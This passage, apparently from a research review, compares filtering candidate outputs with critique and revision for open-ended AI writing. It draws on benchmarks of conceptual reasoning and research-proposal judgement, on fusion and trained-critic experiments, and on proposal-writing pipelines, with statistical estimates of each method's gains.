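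That figure also sets a minimum for Opus 5's LMCA score. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so the LMCA score must have been at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6 = 56. That minimum rises by about three points for every ten points Opus 5 lost on ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues add that the best models were still well below the LMCA ceiling. The correlation was therefore between 0.56 and 0.85.

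On the older measure, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8, half of Opus 4's, though on a small and different set of critiques. Reasoning before answering now helped more; without it, the same model's error was 0.065. Index scores rose roughly linearly from late 2024 to August 2026, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating in about August 2027. In late November, williawa (2026) still called conceptual reasoning a relative weakness of AI systems in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, and argued that this weakness helps keep them safe.

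A correlation over the whole LMCA dataset probably overstates how well a judge would work as a filter. The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the team are almost always strong, so a judge can raise its correlation by recognising who wrote a critique. This doesn't help in best-of-N, where one generator writes every candidate.

The experts seem to agree with one another well enough to support the comparison. In one test, four to six people independently rated up to 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. On a measure combining all the dimensions, their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Discussion reduced nearly all large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right came to agree closely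 on its strength. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how to read the text and one over how compelling an imagined example was.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and filtered the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored 135 of them, three for each of 45 research questions. A score of 1 meant typical model output, and a 5 meant the level of a full-time researcher. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

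Before the paired discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. For judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement reached 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not improve agreement, so the discussions apparently added information that the scores did not contain, though this comparison rests on a few dozen judgements. In 17% of 129 recorded disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Different expectations about how experiments would turn out accounted for 23%, and different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty accounted for 21%.

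For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that met two conditions. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after discussion. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time, or between 70% and 82% depending on which pairs were removed to meet that limit. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

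On 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort, the best of 19 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Baig and colleagues count only Fable 5 as above chance, and only narrowly, but even its score may be luck. The best of 19 independent coin-flippers would score about 60% on average. The models' scores averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points, close to the 5.2 points expected from coin-flippers. Stronger evidence that Fable 5 can judge proposals is that its accuracy rose with effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

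These results come from prompts that included the instructions given to the human raters. When the prompts also included examples of the researchers' past ratings, Kimi K3 reached 66%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often derived crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to mark down.

### What 60% is worth to a filter

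Under the normal model, accuracy on random pairs determines the correlation with quality, ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)), and best-of-80 selection then gains 2.43ρ standard deviations (σ). The table applies these formulas to the TASTE results. Its middle rows exclude the four proposals that each appear in ten pairs, leaving 52 pairs.

| Judge and pairs | Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Gain from best-of-80 |
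|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all pairs | 60% | 0.31 | 0.75σ |
| Researchers, all pairs | 77% | 0.75 | 1.82σ |
| Fable 5, without the four frequent proposals | 62% | 0.37 | 0.89σ |
| Researchers, without the four frequent proposals | 70% | 0.59 | 1.43σ |
| Researchers, different questions, scores at least one point apart | 64% | 0.43 | 1.03σ |

A filter as good as Fable 5 would thus achieve about 40% of the gain of one as good as the researchers. But the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model's gain could be anywhere from zero to 1.4σ.

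These pairs had clear differences, which raises ρ. In the last row, the researchers' agreement is measured on pairs that differ by as little as one point, and the gain from their judgement falls from 1.82σ to 1.03σ. Most pairs in a real pool would be even closer.

Noise in the labels has the opposite effect, lowering Fable 5's measured correlation. If two researchers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.75 between them means that each correlates at √0.75 = 0.87 with the quality they both perceive. Fable 5's correlation with that shared quality would then be 0.31/0.87 = 0.36, and its gain would be 0.87σ. But noisy labels can't account for most of the gap, because Fable 5 was right on only 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the label.

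### Order, the prompt and the wrong priorities

Some of the models' errors come from the order in which the proposals are presented. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points on average. For Fable 5 the change was about four points, no more than when it answered the same question twice. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders. Asking in both orders removes a constant preference for the first or second position, but it doubles the number of queries and doesn't help a model that can't tell which proposal is better.

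A second bias, judging proposals by how well they answer the question that prompted them, does more damage to a filter. The instructions told both raters and models to judge only the idea itself, since every proposal answered its question well enough. Yet when both proposals addressed the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals addressed different questions.

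All the candidates in best-of-N answer the same prompt, so the 18 pairs with a shared question are the closest match to a filter's task. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs. Fable 5 got 31% of them right when it could see the question and 47% when Baig and colleagues hid it. On pairs with different questions, it got 69% right with the question visible and 61% with it hidden. Sixteen of the 19 models did worse than chance on the shared-question pairs when they could see the question. A filter that is reliably worse than chance would do better to return its lowest-scoring candidate. However, 18 pairs are too few to show that the models are reliably worse than chance, and their results aren't independent because every model judged the same pairs.

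TASTE may also understate how well a judge can assess unfiltered drafts. Claude Opus 4.6 had already discarded most of the proposals it wrote, probably including many obviously poor ones. The remaining proposals would then differ less in the features that models can detect, so a second model judge would have little basis for choosing among them.

Models' overall preferences also seem to omit useful information that appears in their answers to narrower questions. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated closely with their overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty were almost unrelated to their overall preferences, yet correlated with the labels at 0.36 to 0.51. Filtering by novelty judgments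 alone might therefore have worked better than filtering by overall preference. This pattern came from the same 92 pairs, so it needs to be tested on new proposals before anyone builds a filter on it.

### Training a judge on expert scores

Expert ratings can also be used to train a better judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and the LMCA ratings. The judge works in three steps:

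1. The prompt contains a position text and a critique, and asks for a single digit from 0 to 9.
2. The model computes a probability for each digit.
3. The program takes the average digit, weighted by those probabilities, as the rating.

The model writes no reasoning and always gives the same rating for the same input. Training raised the probability of digits near the expert's rating, and raised it most for the nearest ones. Training on the average alone would have let the model produce a middling rating by splitting its probability between "terrible" and "excellent".

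Before training, the model badly overrated some worthless critiques (those the expert had rated 0.1 or below). In one held-out test set, it scored 29% of the 58 worthless model-written critiques at 0.9 or above, compared with 10% of the 42 worthless human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. The gap between model-written and human-written critiques suggests that fluency or a confident tone had misled it.

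A judge with that fault makes a poor filter for a large pool. If 70 of 80 drafts were worthless and 29% of those scored 0.9 or above, about 20 worthless drafts would compete with the few good ones for first place. But the 29% probably overstates the rate among fresh drafts. According to the paper, earlier judges helped select the model-written critiques in LMCA, and some were included because those judges rated them highly. The paper describes this selection as weak, and the selection did not target Qwen. But best-of-N selects drafts in a similar way, so the figure may describe the leading candidates in a pool better than ordinary ones.

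Training lowered the ranking error in all five ways of dividing the data and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training lowered the error further in the one division tested, from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the data and 0.053 after twelve, with only 262 critiques to learn from. The improvement held when the critiques were reworded, so the model had not just memorised phrases, although it might still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. According to the paper, a generator trained to score well with this judge would probably find ways to exploit it.

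The result favours filters in one respect. Experts can rate a critique far more easily than they can write out exemplary reasoning about it, and a few hundred ratings were enough to produce a much better judge. This judge returns only a number, however, so it can rank drafts but gives no guidance on how to revise them.

### From a weak judge to a weak critic

One argument drawn from these results is that models should only filter. A critic has to judge the draft, diagnose what is wrong with it and propose a repair, and each step can fail. On this view, a model that often misjudges drafts must be an even worse critic than it is a judge.

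A weak judge makes a weak filter as well as a weak critic, so low accuracy alone doesn't show which use improves the output more. Suppose 60% of a critic's comments improve the draft by 0.5σ and the rest harm it by the same amount. A round of revision then gains 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1σ on average, and seven or eight such rounds would match the 0.75σ that a filter with 60% accuracy gains from 80 candidates. If the generator ignores half of the harmful comments, each round gains 0.2σ, and four rounds are enough. If the generator follows every comment and a harmful one does 1.5 times as much damage as a useful one does good, the average gain is zero. These estimates also assume that later rounds help as much as the first, which the experiments on checkable problems give little reason to expect.

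A critic can be useful if it notices something the generator can improve, even if it can't judge whether the draft is better than its rivals. In the TASTE experiment, the five models' judgments of novelty matched the researchers' preferences fairly well, even though their overall choices were near chance. A comment that another group has already run the proposed experiment could help the generator even if the critic can't judge how much novelty should count.

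Comments can also help when they are partly wrong. Cooper and colleagues noticed that model-written critiques sometimes make a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then show no understanding of it. Such a critique deserves a low score as a finished argument, but a generator using it as feedback might take up the correct point and ignore the rest. The failed Aunt Dahlia objection could be useful in the same way. Someone defending the argument would reply that the first premise only reports a belief, and might then see that the problem is in the second premise. In Bilal and colleagues' angle problem, a mistaken critique did prompt a new and correct attempt, but that is only one case, and Reitich's models often followed bad material when their own answers had been right.

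Some faults in a model's judgment harm both filtering and critique. A model that overrates fluent text will select fluent nonsense when filtering and approve it when critiquing. A model that puts too much weight on answering the prompt will select the drafts that follow it most closely, and when critiquing will presumably ask for revisions that follow it even more closely.

Two measurements would help decide whether a model is more useful as a filter or as a critic. For filtering, experts would rate every draft in a pool that one generator wrote for one prompt, without knowing the judge's scores. This would show how well the judge's scores correlate with the experts' ratings within the pool and how much the drafts vary in quality, which LMCA and TASTE mostly don't measure. For criticism, the generator would write three separate revisions of each draft, one with the critic's comment, one with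 no comment, and one with a comment written for a different draft. Experts would compare the revisions without knowing which was which, and would separately mark each comment as right, partly right or wrong. If partly wrong comments still led to better drafts than no comment did, a critic's accuracy would be a poor guide to its value.

The experiment would then have to give both methods the same token budget, and errors by the expert raters would increase the number of comparisons needed. If one method produced the better text 60% of the time, an experiment with perfect raters would need about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If raters picked the better text only 77% of the time, that method would win only about 55% of comparisons, and the experiment would need about 670.

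## Experiments on open-ended tasks

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so an experiment on it needs a grader. The grader can be a person, a language model, or a formula that counts how many words an answer shares with a reference text. Each rewards some features other than quality, so the choice of grader can affect which method appears better.

### The gap between the best candidate and the final answer

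Thomson Reuters built its language model, Thomson, for legal, tax and news work by giving an open model further training. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe the model and also compare ways of spending extra computation on open-ended tasks from several fields. Every method had the same token budget. The methods included:

- best-of-N;
- beam search, a form of tree search over partial answers;
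- particle filtering, which also works on partial answers but picks the ones to continue at random, favouring those with high scores;
- sequential refinement, the draft-and-revise loop of *Self-Refine*;
- fusion.

Chen and colleagues divide each budget into exploration, which produces the pool of candidates, and exploitation, which turns the pool into one final answer. They take this division from Romano, Raj, Parker and Giofré (2026). They measure a method by the share of the headroom it recovers, where headroom is the difference in quality between the best candidate in the pool and an average single answer.

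Exploration worked well, because the best candidate improved steadily as the budget grew, but exploitation lagged behind. Choosing a candidate with a reward model recovered just 15% of the headroom, because the model's scores correlated only weakly with quality. Using a reward model to guide the search over partial answers made the problem worse by leaving the candidates too similar. Fusion recovered roughly 40%, more than any other method, including sequential refinement and best-of-N.

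In the normal model of best-of-N, the share of the headroom that a filter recovers equals ρ, its correlation with quality. A filter that recovers 15% ranks 55% of random pairs correctly. Fusion did as well as a filter that ranks 63% correctly, slightly more than Claude Fable 5 ranked correctly on research proposals. If both shares held for pools of any size, fusing three candidates would gain 0.34σ, and the reward model would need about 50 candidates to match that.

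The measured headroom probably overstates what any filter could achieve. When a grader's scores contain random error, the highest score among the candidates is partly due to luck. If error accounts for half of the variance in the scores, a filter that always picked the truly best candidate would recover only 71% of the measured headroom. Fusion's 40% would then be more than half of what perfect selection could achieve.

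Filters did even worse in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which measured the same gap on nine datasets of personalised writing, drawn from sources such as news, tweets, Amazon and Yelp. It scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference text. As the pool grew from 1 candidate to 64, the best candidate's score kept rising on all nine datasets, while the score of the candidate chosen by the strongest of four reward models levelled off or fell. With 64 candidates, that reward model recovered 23% of the headroom on the Amazon data and between −5% and 11% on the other eight datasets. The average was about 5%, even though the comparison used the best reward model for each dataset.

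A low share on this measure is partly excusable because two phrasings can be equally good, and a filter cannot identify which one the reference uses. Some of the headroom therefore comes from chance matches with the reference's wording. This part grows with the size of the pool, and no judgement of quality could recover it.

### Writing one answer from several

Fusion combines several candidates into a new answer. The model doesn't have to decide which candidate is best overall, and it can take a good point from an otherwise weak draft. *LLM-Blender* (2023) proposed fusion because a filter can only return an answer that is already in its pool. A ranking model first compared the candidates in pairs. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, then read the task and the top few candidates and wrote a new answer. The idea was that the best candidates often have different strengths and weaknesses,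 so a combination could be better than any of them.

An early test in machine translation used pools of 5 to 200 candidates. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) builds a translation from parts of several candidates, guided by a model that estimates quality without a reference translation. This consistently beat choosing the candidate with the highest estimate. With 5, 10 and 25 candidates, the combined translation scored as well as the best candidate in the pool, recovering all of the headroom. Translation suits this method because every candidate follows the same source sentence, so a phrase from one will often fit into another. The parts of an argument depend more on one another, which may be one reason fusion recovered less of the headroom in the Thomson experiments.

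In their main setting, Chen and colleagues call the model four times for each task, three times to write candidates and once to read all three and write the final answer. Putting the candidates into the context caused two problems. The special markers around each candidate's reasoning often confused the model, so they replaced them with plain labels. The model also tended to copy the candidates' layout in its final answer, so they added an instruction to the prompt that only the original task's format rules apply.

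| Task | One answer | Fusion, four calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests written by legal experts | 89.2 | 91.1 | 1.9 |
| Final review of contracts | 56.3 | 58.7 | 2.4 |
| Legal research | 73.4 | 78.6 | 5.2 |
| Tax questions | 44.0 | 52.8 | 8.8 |
| Financial research | 39.0 | 42.1 | 3.1 |

Vals AI, an outside evaluation company, ran the last three tests. The table shows that fusion with four calls improves on a single answer from one call. Only the comparison at equal budgets shows how fusion ranks against filtering.

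Enlarging the pool by doubling the budget to eight calls left scores flat or lower on four of the five groups of tasks where Chen and colleagues tried it. They conclude that the extra candidates don't improve the final answer. A filter with constant accuracy would still gain slowly from extra candidates, so fusion's advantage over such a filter should be greatest in small pools.

Further training reduced the benefit of fusion. On four groups of tasks, fusion raised the average score of the original open model by 6.1 percentage points but raised Thomson's by only 2.0. A single answer from Thomson scored 71.9, slightly more than the 71.2 that the original model reached with fusion at about four times the cost.

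### Critics that learned from people

A language model's comments on its own work may be poor only because it hasn't been trained to write useful ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer3* with more than 7,000 human annotators. For each answer by a language model, three to five people wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful it was and why. Other people then edited the answer to follow those comments. The NVIDIA team kept the comments of the three annotators who agreed most, because outlying opinions tended to be mistaken. They trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on the comments as a critic and another on the edits as an editor.

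The trained system works as follows:

1. A generator writes an answer.
2. The critic writes ten comments on it.
3. The program discards any comment that calls the answer perfectly helpful and picks up to three of the others at random.
4. The editor reads the task, the answer and the chosen comments, and writes a new version.

When trained only to imitate human edits, the editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments identified clear faults. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to give higher scores to edits that followed the comments. Its examples of bad edits were unchanged copies and edits by people who had ignored the comments and followed their own opinions. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

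They evaluated the system on three sets of requests, and a language model graded the answers to all three. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists mainly of easy questions, such as how the US states got their names, and its scores are statistically corrected for answer length. Arena Hard has much harder requests, many of them about mathematics, code and logic, so it is only partly a test of open-ended writing. MT Bench falls between the two in difficulty. The table gives results for answers by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, with average lengths measured on MT Bench.

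| Version | Arena Hard | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 85.0 | 8.98 | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| The same model as critic and editor | 84.6 | 9.11 | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained critic, same model as editor | 85.4 | 8.94 | 66.2 | 2,321 |
| Trained critic and editor | 87.0 | 9.16 | 62.8 | 2,614 |
| Trained critic and editor, imitation only | 86.4 | 9.12 | 64.4 | 2,284 |
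| Editor trained by imitation, no comments | 84.5 | 9.14 | 67.4 | 2,534 |

The trained critic and editor raised the Arena Hard score by two points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. The evidence is stronger for answers by Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 62.4 to 74.8. The critic and editor started out as copies of that same model, so their advantage came from the human comments and edits, not from greater size or general ability.

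The ordinary self-critique loop did not improve the Arena Hard score, but it raised the AlpacaEval score by seven points, so a developer using only AlpacaEval would have concluded that self-critique worked. The untrained model wrote comments four to five times as long as the trained critic's, often asking for more detail, and the answers became 63% longer.

The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the comments. Both editors learned to imitate the same edits, but only one read comments. Comments raised the Arena Hard score by 1.9 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that comments help with difficult requests but not with easy ones, where an editor can improve the answer without comments. In Bilal and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, rewriting without a critique also produced most of the gain.

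### More drafts, more comments or more edits

Wang and colleagues then increased one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on Arena Hard. When the system produced several answers, they used a reward model to choose which one to return.

| What they increased | With 2 | With 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, with no criticism | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Drafts, each criticised and edited | 89.0 | 90.2 |
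| Useful comments on one draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Edits of one draft | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Each of the four increases improved results by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Extra comments helped about as much as extra drafts but were harder to obtain, because many comments described the answer without suggesting any improvement. The team therefore generated 64 comments to get 16 useful ones, ranking them by how often they contained words such as "however" and "lack". At a single temperature, the critic raised few new points after the first 16 comments, so a pool of comments becomes repetitive, as a pool of answers does.

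These results allow a rough comparison of compute. If the critic's comments are as long as the human ones it learned from, about 440 characters, then two drafts, each with ten comments and one edit, come to about 18,000 characters of generated text, while 16 plain drafts come to about 35,000. The system with criticism scored 89.0 and the filter alone scored 88.5, a difference within the margin of error. Matching the filter with about half as much generated text is still a good result for feedback.

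The largest system combined both approaches. It wrote eight drafts, gathered 16 useful comments on each, edited every draft, and used the reward model to choose one of the edited versions. It scored 91.0, compared with 88.5 for best-of-16. Wang and colleagues say both use about 16 times the tokens of a single answer. That figure fits the eight drafts and eight edits but seems to leave out the comments. At 64 comments per draft, the critic writes 512 comments for each task, or about 225,000 characters, so the whole system would generate as much text as about 120 drafts.

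If the gain measured with 16 drafts is extrapolated to 120 using the normal model, the filter alone would score about 90, assuming that the larger pool causes no over-optimisation. The combined system's lead would shrink to about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. The case is therefore stronger for adding a few comments to a few drafts than for using the largest system.

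Improving the filter also raised the score, from 91.0 to 92.7. The team noticed that the reward model did not always choose the best edited answer, and replaced it with a newer selection model. The final choice is among edited versions only, so the system can't return an original draft even when editing made it worse. Including the eight originals would require only eight more scorings.

As with Thomson, training could capture much of the benefit. After Wang and colleagues trained the generator on the combined system's outputs, it scored 88.4 with a single answer, almost the same as the untrained generator's score with best-of-16.

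### Choosing the most typical answer

Voting normally needs short answers that match exactly, but Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, extend the idea to longer texts. Their method works in four steps:

1. For every pair of candidates, divide the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Do the same for two-word and three-word phrases, and add the three ratios to get a similarity.
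2. Treat the candidates as points joined by links, with the similarities as the strengths of the links, and split them into two groups so as to cut mainly weak links.
3. If the groups are distinct enough, keep the larger one and try to split it again. Otherwise, leave it whole.
4. Return the candidate with the highest total similarity to the others in the final group.

The method tests whether a split is distinct enough by adding up the strengths of the links the split would cut and dividing the sum by the total link strength of the less connected group. It accepts the split if the result is below 0.8. A faster version, ModeX-Lite, compares unfinished candidates every 100 tokens and drops the unusual ones.

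Choi and Li tested ModeX on summarizing news articles, as well as on programming and mathematics problems. The table gives the summaries' ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap in single words with a reference summary.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One summary, average of 16 | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| Self-Refine, four revisions | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| Best of 16, chosen by a language model | 32.7 | 34.5 |
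| Best of 16, chosen by a reward model | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| ModeX, 4 candidates | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| ModeX, 16 candidates | 34.3 | 35.8 |

Selecting by agreement improved results slightly, while revision made them considerably worse. ModeX beat *Self-Refine* even with four candidates, which take fewer calls than four rounds of criticism and revision. Choi and Li conclude that self-correction needs a selection step to stop errors from spreading.

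Another possible cause of the poor result for *Self-Refine* is bad formatting in the revised answers. On the programming problems, the same loop cut Qwen's success rate from 69.9% to 26.2%. Such a large drop suggests that many revised answers were badly formatted, perhaps with commentary mixed into the code. Wang and colleagues saw their untrained editor begin with phrases such as "Here's the edited response:" or offer several alternative versions. Such extra text would also lower the score of a good summary, and a program could remove it without improving the criticism.

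ModeX finds a typical answer, which is a sensible aim for a summary because most candidates will include the main facts. It is less suited to finding unusual insights. In the bus-fare example, five of the eight objections made the same weak point about taxpayers. ModeX would probably return one of those five and discard the single strong objection because no other candidate resembled it. Drawing more candidates would not help, since the weak objection would still be the most common.

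Agreement in wording also doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. Choi and Li show a summary about the origins of life that ModeX chose from a set of candidates. It dates the beginning of life to 3.8 billion years ago, but the evolution of complex life, guided by fragments of DNA, to 4 billion years ago.

*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested a similar method, which converts each answer from a small model into a numerical representation of its meaning, groups nearby answers, and returns a representative of the largest group. On open-ended text, this selector and two simpler ones did no better than a single answer. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of variety among the candidates. The candidate pools in the Thomson and personalised-writing experiments left plenty of room for selection to improve the results, so variety may depend on the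 model and the task. Candidates can also differ in quality without forming groups that reveal which are better.

### Sharing work between attempts

Agents working in parallel can act on one another's discoveries before they finish. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a shared folder and no fixed roles, then compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. On a puzzle about packing shapes tightly, four communicating Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, and the best of four independent agents scored 0.893. On a task to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits, four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced one of 1,957 bytes, and the best independent agent produced one of 3,160 bytes.

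Both tasks allow many solutions, but a program can score every attempt, so the agents can tell which discoveries are worth copying. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Arguments and research proposals usually lack such a measure, so an agent that reads a colleague's draft must judge for itself whether to build on it. A persuasive but mistaken draft could mislead the whole team, while drafting independently would keep the mistake from spreading.

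### What the graders reward

Model graders tend to favour long and fluent text, which gives an unfair advantage to any filter or critic with the same preference. Suppose quality and length vary independently among the candidates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's score is their sum. The filter uses the same sum plus random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 16 then raises quality and length by about 1.0 each, so the grader's score rises by about 2.0. A critic that raised quality by 1.5 without changing the length would raise the score by only 1.5, even though its answers would be better than the filter's.

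A biased critic can benefit even more than a biased filter because it can lengthen every draft. In the NVIDIA experiment, the untrained critic's feedback often included requests for more detail, and its AlpacaEval score rose. But length can't explain the whole gain, because AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the trained critic with an untrained editor scored higher still with answers only 6% longer than the originals.

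ROUGE has different biases. A version that counts unmatched words against a summary penalises length, so a loop that adds detail to every draft could score lower on ROUGE but higher with a model grader. Choi and Li's filter, ModeX, also closely resembles ROUGE, their grader. ModeX favours the candidate that shares the most words and phrases with the other candidates, while ROUGE favours the one that shares the most with the reference. If the reference is at all like the candidates, ModeX could easily raise ROUGE scores, whether or not readers would prefer the summaries it picks.

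Chen and colleagues report how well several automatic graders agreed with four legal experts on long answers to legal questions. ROUGE-L scores correlated with the experts' judgements at only 0.11, and overall scores from a language model at 0.35. The low correlation for ROUGE-L is a reason to doubt that small differences in ROUGE are meaningful for news summaries and personalised writing, although these tasks differ from answering legal questions.

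Their own grader, DeCE, reached 0.78. It starts from an expert's answer and separates the points that any good answer must contain from those that are only helpful. A language model then checks what share of the required points the new answer covers, and what share of the new answer's claims the expert's answer supports. Experts reviewed the points the model had extracted and revised about 12% of them.

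DeCE needs an expert's answer to every question, so it can grade outputs in an experiment but can't serve as a filter on a new task. In an experiment, the expert's answer gives the grader information that the filter and the critic lack, so they are less likely to share its mistakes. But a research question can have several good proposals that don't overlap, and such a grader would mark down any that differed from the expert's.

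Human grading plays only a small part in these comparisons. The Thomson team ran a large blind study in which 35 legal editors compared answers to 3,035 of their own requests, but it compared Thomson with other companies' systems and did not include fusion. On legal requests, the editors preferred Thomson's answers overall and rated them 5 to 10 points higher for completeness than its competitors' answers, while ratings for legal soundness differed by less than 3 points. People, too, may reward a fuller answer that is no more correct, although completeness is useful to a lawyer.

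Wang and colleagues had three people grade their combined system's answer to each of 50 general requests. They excluded six requests because at least one annotator considered both answers invalid. Among the remaining 44, the system's answer was better in 16 cases, about the same in 21 and worse in 7. The annotators mainly credited better factual accuracy, coherence and conciseness, so they were not simply rewarding length. If the two kinds of answer were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

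The annotators compared the combined system with a single unedited answer, not with the winner of best-of-16. Their preferences therefore support using extra computation but do not show whether criticism adds more than filtering. With ties counted as half a win, the combined system won 60% of the 44 comparisons. Reliably detecting an advantage of that size takes about 200 comparisons, even with perfect raters, and the difference between two good methods is likely to be smaller.

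## Reports from pipelines that write proposals and arguments

Several teams have built systems that write research proposals or arguments in bulk and then sort, compare or revise them. Most wanted good proposals or material for a dataset and did not set out to compare filtering with feedback, but their reports still show where each method has problems on real open-ended work. Baig and colleagues give the fullest account, in an appendix on how they produced the proposals for TASTE, their benchmark of research judgement.

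### From 80 proposals to three

The pipeline started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have led to it. The team discarded questions that gave away a proposal's main insight, added some of its own, and had 67 questions, which it later cut to 45. For each question, the pipeline had five steps:

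1. Brainstorming. Opus 4.6 answered the question in 20 separate runs and wrote four different proposals in each, making 80.
2. Filtering. A grader, also Opus 4.6, rated every proposal from 1 to 5. One grading call covered about ten questions, with four proposals for each. The pipeline repeated each call five times with the questions and proposals in shuffled order, took each proposal's median rating and used the mean to break ties. It kept the best of the four proposals from each run, leaving 20.
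3. Scoring. A model rated how closely each of the 20 resembled the nearest human proposal, from 1 (a different area of AI safety) to 5 (the same project).
4. Choice. An agent picked three proposals, looking for high similarity scores and for variety, both within the question and across the whole collection. People gave it feedback on the variety.
5. Polishing. A model expanded each proposal to 400–500 words and compressed it again to 200–250. It did this ten times independently, and a judge picked one of the ten versions.

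The pipeline varied the drafts by changing the background reading. The prompt included summaries of relevant papers in 15 of the 20 runs and omitted them in the other five. Omitting them from some runs is sensible, because Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, cite evidence that models given retrieved papers tend to stay close to them and produce less varied output.

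To guard against score saturation, the grader's instructions also said that most proposals in a batch should get a 1 or a 2 and that a 5 should almost never appear.

The pipeline never put the grader's scores or reasons into a generator's prompt, so the grader served only as a filter. The polishing step revised proposals without feedback. Its prompt gave the same instructions for every proposal, such as checking whether the approach answers the research question and naming any hard part that the draft skips.

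People acted as critics before the pipeline ran, when Baig and colleagues developed it by reading proposals and adjusting the prompts. The generator and grader prompts share a list of common failures, including glossing over the hardest step and inventing categories to organise ideas. People need to write advice like this only once for it to apply to every later draft, but it can't address problems specific to one draft.

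Revision was a larger part of the pipeline than a reader would guess from the numbers 80, 20 and 3. Brainstorming on 67 questions produced about 940,000 words of proposals. Polishing 135 proposals ten times each produced about 910,000 words, counting both the long and the short versions. The last judge chose only among polished versions, so the pipeline could not return an original proposal even if it was better than its polished versions.

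### Keeping the best of each four

Keeping the best 20 of all 80 proposals is more selective than keeping the best one from each run of four. If quality is normally distributed, a perfect filter gains about 1.27σ on average with the first method and 1.03σ with the second. The difference is smaller with a weak filter. If the grader's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the gains are 0.38σ and 0.31σ.

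Grouping reduces the gain from filtering more if some runs are better than others, for example because their background papers were more useful. If a quarter of the variance in quality comes from differences between runs, picking the best of each four proposals improves average quality by only 0.89σ, because the filter has to keep a proposal from every weak run.

However, the pipeline then chose three of the 20 survivors, so the average survivor matters less than the few best proposals. If quality doesn't depend on the run, the probability that the three best of the 80 proposals all come from different runs is (76/79) × (72/78), or 89%. In that case, a perfect filter that kept one proposal from each run would keep all three.

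Grouping may preserve variety in return for this small loss. The four proposals in a run had to differ from one another, but separate runs could produce the same idea. If the grader scored that idea highly, the top quarter could consist largely of copies of it, whereas grouping guarantees that one proposal survives from every set of background papers.

The grader had to spread its ratings over each batch in fixed proportions, so a 3 in a strong batch could mean a better proposal than a 3 in a weak one. The four proposals from one run were in the same batch, so the strength of the batch affected them all equally and could not change which of them won. Baig and colleagues chose their way of combining the five ratings because it agreed best with a small earlier set of human judgements, and they think other ways would quite likely work better.

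### What the scorer knew and the generator did not

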